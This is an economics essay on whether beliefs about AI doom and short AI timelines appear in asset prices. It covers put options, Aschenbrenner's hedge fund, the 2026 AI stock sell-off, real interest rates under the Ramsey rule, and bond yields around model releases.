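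The argument also assumes that investors who start to worry will push prices down. A textbook formula shows when they would. If a share pays a dividend *D* that grows at rate *g*, and investors require a return *r*, its price is *D*/(*r* − *g*). If there is also a yearly chance *h* that the world ends, the price becomes *D*/(*r* + *h* − *g*). With *r* − *g* at 3%, a 1% yearly chance of doom lowers the price from 33 times the dividend to 25 times, a fall of a quarter. So Cowen is right that the end of the world is bad for prices once investors believe in it. But most evidence that AI is dangerous is also evidence that it is powerful. If the same news raises expected growth by one percentage point, the price does not change. Since 2024 the doom claim has spread, and senior staff at Anthropic now make it in public, yet AI stocks boomed until the summer of 2026.

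In his August 2026 version of the argument, *Mistakes in financial economics*, Cowen asks much less of people worried about AI. He says they should spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on put options, keep the rest of their money in ordinary long positions (which gain when prices rise), and regard the premiums as a mistaken insurance policy if nothing happens. Some of his critics had said that markets price long-term risks badly. That contradicts the efficient market hypothesis, which holds that prices already reflect public information, so nobody should expect to beat the market by using it. Cowen replied that if the critics are right, they have even more reason to buy puts. Since few or none of them do, he suspects that deep down they don't expect AI to turn out so badly.

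### When a put pays a believer

A put option is a contract that pays if an asset falls below a set price by a set date. The buyer pays a fixed premium and can't lose more than that, whereas someone who shorts a share loses more as its price rises. Cowen recommends puts that are far "out of the money", with a set price well below today's. Suppose an index stands at 100 and a one-year put with a set price of 70 costs 0.5. If the index ends the year at 50, the buyer collects 20, or forty times the premium. If it ends at 75, the put expires worthless, although the buyer might have sold it at a profit during a panic earlier in the year.

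A put helps someone who fears extinction only if it pays out early enough. Prices must fall a lot before the catastrophe and before the put expires, which wouldn't happen if nobody noticed an AI takeover until it was complete. The exchange and the broker must still be working and able to pay, which a war that closed the exchanges would prevent. The owner also needs time to use the money, and a crash two weeks before the end would leave too little.

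Suppose $5,000 a year buys puts that pay $100,000 in a crash, so they break even if the chance of a crash is 5% a year. A believer gives doom a 20% chance over ten years and expects a crash to come first in half of those cases. The chance of a crash that precedes doom is then 10% over the decade, or about 1% a year, so the expected payout is about $1,000 a year for a $5,000 premium.

The same puts also pay in ordinary crashes. If those have a 4% chance each year, the believer breaks even, while a sceptic who agrees about ordinary crashes loses $1,000 a year on average. Believing in doom therefore improves the deal by only $1,000 a year, and whether the puts are worth buying depends mostly on how likely ordinary crashes are. But on the same assumptions, someone who gives doom an 80% chance over the decade should put the probability of a crash on the way to doom at about 7% in each year that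 the world survives, and should buy the puts for that reason alone. As with prepaid bets, the challenge is strongest against people who are nearly certain of doom.

Cowen can answer that insurance is often worth buying at an expected loss. People insure their houses because a dollar is worth more to them after a fire. If a believer values a dollar in a crash as much as $1.25 in normal times, the puts above are worth buying at a 4% chance of a crash instead of 5%. Under a common assumption in economics, a dollar is worth that much to a person whose spending has fallen by a fifth. Money during a visible crisis could be worth far more than that to someone who wants to prevent a disaster. Cowen adds that many or most bad scenarios have intermediate stages of great worry, when puts would pay off before everyone dies. This should persuade someone who expects a series of worsening accidents, but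 not someone who expects a sudden takeover by a deceptive AI.

Holding protection against a crisis for years is expensive, though. VIXM, a fund that gains when markets expect larger price swings, lost about 90% of its value in roughly five years. Even the Covid crash of 2020 only brought it back to its price from about three and a half years earlier. A believer who is right about a crisis but buys this protection five years too early can lose nearly all of the money before the crisis begins.

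### The case for owning AI stocks

Cowen's August post replied to Tom Chivers, a science journalist. Chivers's median expectation is that AI will boost the economy enormously, which would make shorting a terrible idea. He also sees a real risk that AI kills everyone, in which case shorting would be pointless. As Cowen says, an investor can get around the first problem by holding a cheap put alongside a portfolio of stocks. But if AI kills everyone, the put helps only if the market crashes first.

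Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, reports that the investment advice he gets from people worried about AI safety is mostly bullish. He took their advice to buy Nvidia, but not their advice to get a job at Anthropic for the stock. They believe that AI capabilities will accelerate dramatically and that this might lead to extinction, but the first belief matters more to an investor. In financial terms, he writes, the opposite view is that AI is all a bubble. Yglesias finds it a little embarrassing for the worriers that their portfolios so closely resemble the optimists'.

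Cowen responds that long positions reveal little about their owners' beliefs, because they earn a normal return even if the owner is completely wrong about AI. That is fair for an index fund, but less so for the out-of-the-money call options on index funds that some of Yglesias's contacts recommend. These expire worthless unless the market rises unusually far, so their buyers risk as much on their beliefs as buyers of puts do. But buying these calls shows a belief in short timelines, not in doom.

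A high estimate of the chance of doom is not by itself a reason to hold fewer stocks. *Do negative potential effects of AI imply shorting the market?* (2025), which reposts part of an essay from the blog Model Thinking, derives this from a standard model of portfolio choice. In this model, the best mix of stocks and bonds depends on their returns, their riskiness and the investor's dislike of risk. The chance of doom doesn't affect the mix, because extinction makes every asset equally worthless. But the model assumes that returns follow the same pattern every year, so it leaves out the crash before extinction that Cowen has in mind.

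*Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) gives a reason for worried people to own more AI stock than others do. Chen, an economist at the US Federal Reserve Board, had AI agents write nearly all of the paper. Its model includes a small chance each year of a "singularity", a sudden jump in AI productivity that raises total consumption by 50% but halves the typical household's share of it. The household's consumption falls by a quarter (1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75), and at the model's level of risk aversion, an extra dollar becomes about 3.2 times as valuable to it. At the same time, the dividends of AI companies more than triple, while those of other companies rise by only a fifth. AI stocks pay most when the household most needs money, so the household will pay extra for them.

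With a 1% yearly chance of a singularity and no risk of extinction, AI stocks in Chen's model trade at 26.5 times their dividends and other stocks at 13.3. If a fifth of singularities kill everyone, the figures fall to 20.5 and 12.0. Extinction risk makes AI stocks cheaper in the model, but they still cost much more than other stocks relative to dividends. Chen admits to several mistakes in the paper, including a flawed proposition about when households would block AI development, but the price comparison doesn't rely on that proposition. A bigger limitation is that the model describes a single household whose beliefs set the market price, so it can't be used to work out what a believer should do when the market disagrees.

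Remmelt Ellen, who wants to organise resistance to AI companies, staked $5,000 against $25,000 from Marcus Abramovitch that the AI market would crash by the end of 2026. Ellen would have won if at least two of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia's data-centre business had missed certain revenue targets. He needed a chance of more than 1 in 6 for the bet to be favourable, and he put it at about a quarter, while Abramovitch put it at about 4%. Ellen thought AI companies were burning too much money on products that were becoming interchangeable, and both men expected AI to advance more gradually than forecasts of AGI by 2027 implied. Because the bet was based on doubts about the business, someone who expected AI to be powerful enough to kill everyone would have had little reason to join Ellen. By early 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had passed their targets, and Abramovitch asked for payment.

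### The sell-off of October and November 2026

AI stocks did crash that autumn, which gives Cowen's advice a rough test. On Friday 30 October the Nasdaq-100, an index dominated by technology companies, fell 3.4%, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI investors hedge against losses amid tech stock selloff*. The worst day was 20 November, when the S&P 500, which covers the largest US companies, fell 3.7% and Nvidia fell 14%, according to Inquisitr's *S&P 500 and Dow enter correction as AI stocks sell off* (2026). The S&P 500 ended more than 10% below its recent high, and the Nasdaq-100 was briefly more than 20% below its own.

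Someone who had followed Cowen's advice by buying puts on the whole market would have gained little. A put with a strike price 20% below the S&P 500's peak was still out of the money, so its owner could profit only by selling it to someone more worried about a further fall. A put bought in January would have done worse. The November fall only returned the broader Nasdaq Composite to roughly where it had started the year, so a put with a strike price well below that level expired worthless.

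Puts on individual AI companies did much better. IREN, a bitcoin miner that now also runs data centres for AI, fell 41% in October, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness rebuilt AI exposure ahead of October selloff*. A put with a strike price 30% below IREN's starting price would have paid 11% of that starting price, nearly three times its cost if the premium had been 4% of the starting price. But premiums are high on shares this volatile, and many people wanted the same protection. Trading in puts on CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, reached a record in October.

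Fear of AI itself seems to have played a small part in the sell-off. The Jerusalem Post attributes the drop to the rising cost of borrowing for data centres and chips, and to falling share prices. A strategist quoted in MarketWatch's *Nasdaq-100 tumbles into its third correction this year as AI worries mount* (2026) said investors no longer assumed that all AI spending was worthwhile. These are doubts about profits, much like Ellen's.

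Politics may be an exception. *AI fears overtake Democratic sweep as Nasdaq enters correction territory* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that data-centre stocks also fell just after the US midterm elections, because investors expected more regulation and oversight from Congress. Worry about AI can therefore lower prices without any investor expecting to die. Pessimists have a good reason to short AI companies if they think governments will soon restrict AI, but not if they think governments will fail to act, even though that would frighten them more.

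### Aschenbrenner's fund

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has made the largest bet on the short-timeline claim. In June 2024 he published *Situational Awareness*, an essay in which he predicted that AI would be capable of most mental work by around 2027. He then started a hedge fund of the same name with about $225 million, and reportedly put nearly all his own wealth into the fund (DaveManuel.com, *Every Position in Leopold Aschenbrenner's Q1 2026 13F*, 2026).

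At the end of March 2026 the fund reported $13.68 billion of US stocks and options, of which $8.46 billion was in puts, nearly all on chip makers and other AI hardware companies. The $8.46 billion is the value of the underlying shares, and the premiums would have been much smaller. The fund also owned shares in companies that supply AI with power, storage and data centres. Aschenbrenner apparently thought that the market had overpriced chip stocks relative to those suppliers. The puts were not a hedge against extinction or a sign of fear, although they made the fund look as if it had taken Cowen's advice.

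The fund gained 439% in the first half of 2026 and reached $45 billion. *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that it was borrowing three to four dollars for every dollar of its own. At three borrowed dollars, a 25% fall in the value of the holdings wipes out an investor's capital. In late July memory-chip stocks fell by about 30%, and banks demanded more collateral. Puts like those of March might have reduced the losses, but by then the fund was long chips and short software, according to The Next Web's *The man who wrote the AI-boom bible just got margin-called*, and it lost money on the software shares too. Aschenbrenner sold most of the fund's public holdings to the investment firm Citadel at more than 10% below market value. About $10 billion remained, including a stake in Anthropic.

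Dina (2026), in *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’*, reports from a letter dated 24 November that Aschenbrenner's fund lost 65% in the third quarter but was still up 88.5% for the year to September. Before that quarter, the fund had grown to about 5.39 times its starting value. Aschenbrenner still expects superintelligence in 2028, but the fund has stopped borrowing and suspended short selling. At the end of September it again held AI stocks, including more than $440 million of the cloud company SharonAI, whose shares fell 58% in October. The fund may have sold before then.

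The Decoder's *Aschenbrenner's AI thesis could be correct, his timing and leverage were not* points out that the building boom Aschenbrenner predicted happened, and that some of the stocks recovered just after he had to sell. This bears on Cowen's 2024 remark that a real pessimist should use leverage, because Aschenbrenner was right about the direction of the industry for two years and borrowing still nearly ruined him within a month. Someone who shares his beliefs could reasonably take a much smaller position, or none. His holdings also provide almost no evidence about doom, since the same portfolio would suit an investor who put the risk at 1% and one who put it at 20%.

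### Saving, borrowing and careers

Most people who worry about AI don't run hedge funds, so their ordinary decisions about money are a better guide to what they believe. The evidence on those decisions is thin and mostly anecdotal. Caplan, for example, says he has never met a pessimist who claims to be borrowing heavily.

Careers are the clearest case of people making sacrifices for their beliefs. Coxon, for instance, gave up a job at Anthropic. Keeping a job at an AI company is harder to interpret. An employee may be there to make AI safer, but is also paid partly in shares that rise sharply if AI succeeds, which is why Yglesias's friends recommended such a job as an investment.

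Family plans are also hard to interpret. Aschenbrenner married Avital Balwit, chief of staff to Anthropic's chief executive, in the summer of 2026, and Roytburg quotes her joking that their wedding planners thought the couple had lost it when she mentioned the singularity. Expecting superintelligence in two years is no reason to put off a wedding. Decisions about children and pensions would be more informative, because their consequences last for decades. In an online discussion of how to plan for AI, one 34-year-old reported saving less for retirement, no longer postponing things they had always wanted to do, and being less likely to have biological children. But the same person did not intend to spend all their savings, and cited a partner's age as another reason they doubted they would have children.

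An uncertain belief justifies partial changes like these. Suppose someone gives doom a 20% chance before they retire. A dollar in their pension is then worth about 80 cents to them, other things being equal. If their employer adds 50 cents to each dollar, the total is still worth $1.20, so they should keep contributing. Short timelines may even be a reason to save more. In Chen's model, households lose much of their income from work to AI, and people with capital would be better protected.

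The portfolio model from Model Thinking also covers spending. In its simplest form, a yearly chance of doom *h* raises the share of wealth a person should spend each year by *h*/*η*, where *η* measures their dislike of risk. A 10% chance of doom over ten years is about 1% a year, so someone with $500,000 in savings should spend an extra $5,000 a year if *η* is 1, or $1,250 if *η* is 4. Neither increase calls for a loan or would be large enough for Caplan to notice.

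## What real interest rates say about AI timelines and extinction

If most savers spent more because they thought the world might end, lenders would have less money to offer and interest rates would rise. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in a January 2023 Effective Altruism Forum post that because long-term real interest rates were low, investors as a group could not be expecting AI to transform the economy or kill everyone within the next 30 to 50 years. This test doesn't depend on any particular pessimist accepting a public bet. The academic version, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), has since been retitled and was revised in June 2026.

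### Why expecting to be rich or dead raises rates

People who expect AI to make them far richer next year have little reason to save now, because a dollar is worth more to them while they are still comparatively poor. People who expect to be dead next year have no reason to save either. Both groups save less and try to borrow more, so borrowers have to offer lenders a higher rate. Economists summarise this in the Ramsey rule:

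*r* = *ρ* + *σg*.

Here *r* is the real interest rate, *g* is the growth rate, and *ρ* is how much people discount the future, partly because they may not live to see it. *σ* is how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer. If *ρ* is 1% and *σ* is 1, growth of 2% a year gives a real rate of 3%, and growth of 30%, the usual benchmark for transformative AI, gives 31%. Real rates never went above 5% in the data Chow and colleagues collected on inflation-linked bonds.

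They checked the rule against the history of such bonds in the US, Britain, Australia and Canada. Higher real rates tended to precede faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. By that pattern, the US rate at the end of 2022 implied growth of about 2.6% a year for a decade. But the earliest records start only in 1985, the periods overlap, and none of the four countries came near 30% growth.

"Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates" found almost no evidence on how extinction risk affects rates, so it relied on studies of individuals. When a new AIDS treatment reached parts of Malawi, people who could now expect to live longer saved more and spent more on education. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These studies support the idea that people invest less when they expect to die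 young. But some people who fear extinction may still save for the futures in which they survive.

### What the model predicts

The 31% figure assumes that everyone is certain of a boom. For a more realistic estimate, Chow and colleagues used Ajeya Cotra's 2022 forecast, smoothed to a 2% chance of transformative AI each year until 2030, 3% until 2036 and 4% until 2052. In their model, AI kills everyone in 15% of the cases in which it arrives, and raises growth to 30% in the rest. Without transformative AI the 30-year real rate is 2.8%, and with Cotra's timelines it is 5.9%. Other timelines give these increases:

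| Chance of transformative AI | Increase in the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 percentage points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 |
| 45% by 2043 (Cotra) | about 3 |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 |
| 50% by 2027 | 13.0 |

Raising the chance that AI is fatal from 0 to 100% moves the predicted rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%. The change is small because a bond repaying a dollar in 30 years is nearly worthless to today's lender in either case. Nobody can spend the dollar if everyone is dead, and if the economy has grown by 30% a year for 30 years, people are about 2,600 times richer, so with *σ* at 1 the dollar is worth 1/2,600 as much to them.

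Cotra's yearly chances add up to about 63% by 2052, so the bond is worth having only in the other 37% of cases. To compensate, a lender needs roughly 3.4% more a year, since 1.034³⁰ is about 1/0.37, and this rate is close to the model's answer. The rate is a little lower when AI is safe, because a boom that starts late leaves less time to get rich.

Real interest rates can therefore be used to test the short-timeline claim, but they are a weak test of the doom claim. A 10% real rate wouldn't by itself show whether investors expected rapid growth or extinction. A moderate risk of extinction would also be hard to detect. A 10% chance of extinction within ten years would add only about one percentage point to the ten-year rate, and changes in government borrowing or central-bank policy can move the rate by that much.

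### Long timelines or a mistaken market

At the end of 2022, the US 30-year real rate was 1.6%. Chow and colleagues took this to mean that either transformative AI is unlikely for decades and investors know it, or investors are badly wrong and anyone who knows better can profit.

They leaned towards the first explanation because they think the efficient market hypothesis is a good starting point. On that view, a bond's current price may be wrong, but nobody can predict in which direction. As an example of how much investors can work out, they cite the economist Armen Alchian, who noticed in 1954 that shares of lithium producers had soared after hydrogen bomb tests. He correctly inferred that the bombs used lithium, a fact that was then secret. They concede that the hypothesis is hard to test, because anyone who calls a price wrong must first assume a theory of the right price. Here that theory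 is the Ramsey rule.

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) also takes low rates as evidence of long timelines, and calls a one-year real rate of 1.2% "utterly at odds" with AGI within 20 years. This misuses the argument, because a one-year rate depends on what people expect over the next year. Someone who is sure of AGI in 2040 has no reason to be less willing to make a loan in 2023 that is repaid in 2024. The relevant rate is the 30-year one, which was 1.6% in May 2023.

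There are two ways to profit if investors are wrong. One is to short long-term government bonds, whose prices fall when interest rates rise. A bond with a "duration" of 20 years loses roughly 20% of its price when rates rise by one percentage point. A fund of long-term TIPS, US government bonds whose payments rise with inflation, had that duration, so a three-point rise would have cut its price by about 60%. Christiano, a prominent believer in AI risk, had written that he was short 30-year government bonds.

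The other way is to borrow, which suits a pessimist for the same reason a prepaid bet does. Chow and colleagues suggested spending the borrowed money on AI safety. But few people can borrow for decades at the government's rate, so borrowing is more practical for a wealthy foundation than for a worried employee.

### The rise in real rates since 2022

Real rates are higher now than when Chow and colleagues wrote. The 30-year real rate averaged 2.58% in December 2025 (St. Louis Fed, *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 30-Year Constant Maturity*, 2026). Halperin put it at 2.75% on 31 March 2026 (Mercatus Center, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, 2026). In August the Treasury sold 30-year TIPS at a real yield of 2.973%, the highest since October 2001 (Enna, *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%*, 2026). The yield was about 2.95% on 24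 September (Kotok, *The Scott Bessent Trade*, 2026).

Later yields on 30-year TIPS have to be estimated from ordinary 30-year Treasury bonds, which yielded 5.295% on 23 November, down from a peak of 5.664% on 5 October (Morningstar's *30-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 5.295%* (2026)). Subtracting the inflation rate of about 2.3% implied by bond prices in August leaves a real rate of about 3.0% in late November and 3.4% at the peak. Ten-year TIPS yielded 2.95% in early December (Lange's *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation* (2026)). Both 10-year and 30-year TIPS yielded 1.6% at the end of 2022, so yields at both maturities have risen by about 1.35 points.

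If AI were the only cause, that rise would imply a little over a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043, based on the table above. The rise is far smaller than the 6.5 points the model predicts for an even chance within ten years. Investors also demand about the same rate to lend for 30 years as for ten. Someone who expects AGI in the early 2030s should demand a much higher rate for the longer loan, because they should expect explosive growth in the 2040s.

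Higher rates also have more ordinary explanations. Chinn (2026), in *Is It Real?*, showed that the rise in ten-year yields since February was mostly in real rates, which rules out higher expected inflation as the main cause. Enna blames the inflation shock from the war in Iran and heavier borrowing by governments and companies, but South (2026), in *The 30-Year Treasury Hits a 19-Year High*, says that neither inflation nor Federal Reserve rate rises were responsible. The 30-year rate had already risen by about a percentage point before 2026 began, so this year's events explain less than a third of the increase.

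Halperin thinks that central banks' fight against inflation probably explains most of the rise in real rates since the pandemic. He also thinks AI companies are probably pushing rates up by borrowing to build data centres, and cites a Meta bond of about $27 billion. If so, AI is already affecting real rates, but not in the way the argument requires, because a company will borrow to build a data centre if it expects a good profit, even if it expects the economy to grow at only 3%. Ordinary optimism about growth could also have raised rates, since with *σ* at 1 an extra percentage point of expected growth adds a percentage point to the rate. Nobody has separated these causes convincingly. Halperin concludes that rates still rule out explosive growth in the near term, but can't be used to tell whether investors expect 5% growth instead of 2% or 3%.

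### What a bond short would have earned

Suppose someone shorted $100 of 30-year TIPS in January 2023 at a real yield of 1.6%. The bond now has about 26 years left, and at a real yield of 2.95% its price after inflation is about $76. The short seller has gained $24 from the fall in price but has paid about $6 in interest on the bond. If the cash from the sale earned 1.6% above inflation, it covered those payments and the profit was about 24% over nearly four years. If the cash only kept up with inflation, the profit was about 18%. A small investor whose broker paid no interest on the cash would have made about 8%, assuming inflation of 3% a year.

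The trade therefore made money, but much less than the 60% that Chow and colleagues had described, and owning AI shares returned far more. Investors also had to wait, since yields had not moved by May 2023. The profit doesn't show that anyone's timelines were right, because an investor who knew nothing about AI and expected only larger deficits would have made the same profit from the same short.

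### Would investors correct a mistake in time?

Like a put, a bond short pays nothing if a hostile AI takes over before prices move, as Chow and colleagues acknowledge. They reply that anyone who refuses the trade for this reason must believe that the takeover will be very sudden and that investors will notice nothing beforehand. Yudkowsky believes roughly this, but many people with short timelines expect several years of visible change first. This reason also doesn't justify refusing to borrow, because borrowing benefits a pessimist even if rates never move.

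A more general problem is that the investors who could move bond prices may have little reason to make the trade. Private investors held about $17 trillion of Treasury bonds in early 2023, so AI researchers could not have moved the price with their savings. Pension funds and banks could have, but their managers are judged on results every year, and a trade based on a correct belief about 2033 might earn nothing in 2026. An investor with short timelines and a lot of capital also has more direct ways to bet on AI. Aschenbrenner, who gave Chow and colleagues comments on their post, made his known bets on chip and data-centre companies. Bond prices may therefore mostly reflect the opinions of people who have never thought hard about transformative AI. The lithium story doesn't refute this, because those buyers were profiting from a fact about the present.

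### Models in which AI raises rates further or lowers them

The size and even the direction of the effect depend on who gets the income from AI. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, assumes that machines will take over all work and that the income will go to households in proportion to their wealth at that moment. Households therefore compete to own capital before AI arrives, and they lend only at high rates because lending means giving up capital that would have earned them a share of that income. In the model, one-year rates rise to about 10% with Cotra's timelines and 16% with shorter ones from Metaculus, compared with about 3% without this competition. Thirty-year rates are about 12% with either set of timelines.

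If this were right, today's 3% rate would be even stronger evidence against short timelines. But households in the model save about 80% of what the economy produces, which Maresca admits is extreme. The households are also identical, so saving doesn't give any of them a larger share than before.

Maresca's second model drops the assumption that households are alike and gives the opposite result. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), the interest rate on safe bonds falls to nearly zero while growth rises from 2% to 11%. The extra return that investors expect from shares rises from 6% to over 20%. AI shifts wealth towards people who own risky assets. People who depend on wages expect to lose income, so they want safe savings even in a boom. The household in Chen's model, which loses a quarter of its consumption in a singularity, would want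 safe savings for the same reason.

Chow and colleagues had considered inequality and thought it would only weaken their result. Wealthy investors have the most influence on prices, and if they expect to become much richer, they should save less. Whether rates rise or fall therefore depends on whether those investors or frightened workers set the price of safe bonds. Growth of 11% is well below the 30% benchmark, but almost anyone would say it vindicated short timelines. If Maresca's second model is right, low real rates are not evidence against such growth.

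The link could also be weaker if growth comes in the form of new products. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that growth "is not really one thing". Someone who expects AI to produce a cure for ageing, which no amount of money can buy today, has a reason to save for it, however rich they expect to be.

### How yields move when AI companies release new models

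Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, tested directly whether good news about AI raises rates. The July 2026 version of their paper covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI released a major model. On average, yields fell around these dates instead of rising, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks.

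To separate good news from bad, Andrews and Farboodi checked whether Metaculus users moved their forecasts for AGI earlier or later around each release. Yields fell mainly around the 17 releases after which forecasts moved earlier. They compared the results with thousands of sets of randomly chosen dates. Chance alone would produce a result as extreme as the one for those 17 releases less than 1% of the time, measured over 15 trading days on either side of a release and corrected for the number of bonds tested. The evidence is weaker over longer windows, and removing the two or three most influential releases can make the result statistically insignificant.

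In the simplest economic model, falling yields mean that investors expect slower consumption growth or see a smaller chance of an extreme outcome such as extinction or unlimited abundance. The second explanation is hard to believe because the yearly chance of such an outcome would have fallen by a total of 2.9 percentage points over all 30 releases, so it must have started at 2.9% or more. That is hard to reconcile with a 30-year real rate of 1.6% at the end of 2022.

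Andrews and Farboodi discuss several alternatives. Maresca's second model fits the fall in yields, as does a theory in which AI enriches wealthy people who save most of their gains, partly in bonds. Faster growth might also make US government debt safer, although the price of insurance against a US default showed no clear pattern around the releases. None of these explains why yields did not rise after disappointing releases. Even those releases may have been mildly good news, since forecasts of human-level AI by 2040 rose slightly around them too.

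The paper is good evidence that bond investors react to AI, but it undermines using low rates as evidence of long timelines. It also gives believers in short timelines a reason not to short bonds, because a short seller would have lost money, on average, around the AI releases that made short timelines look more likely.
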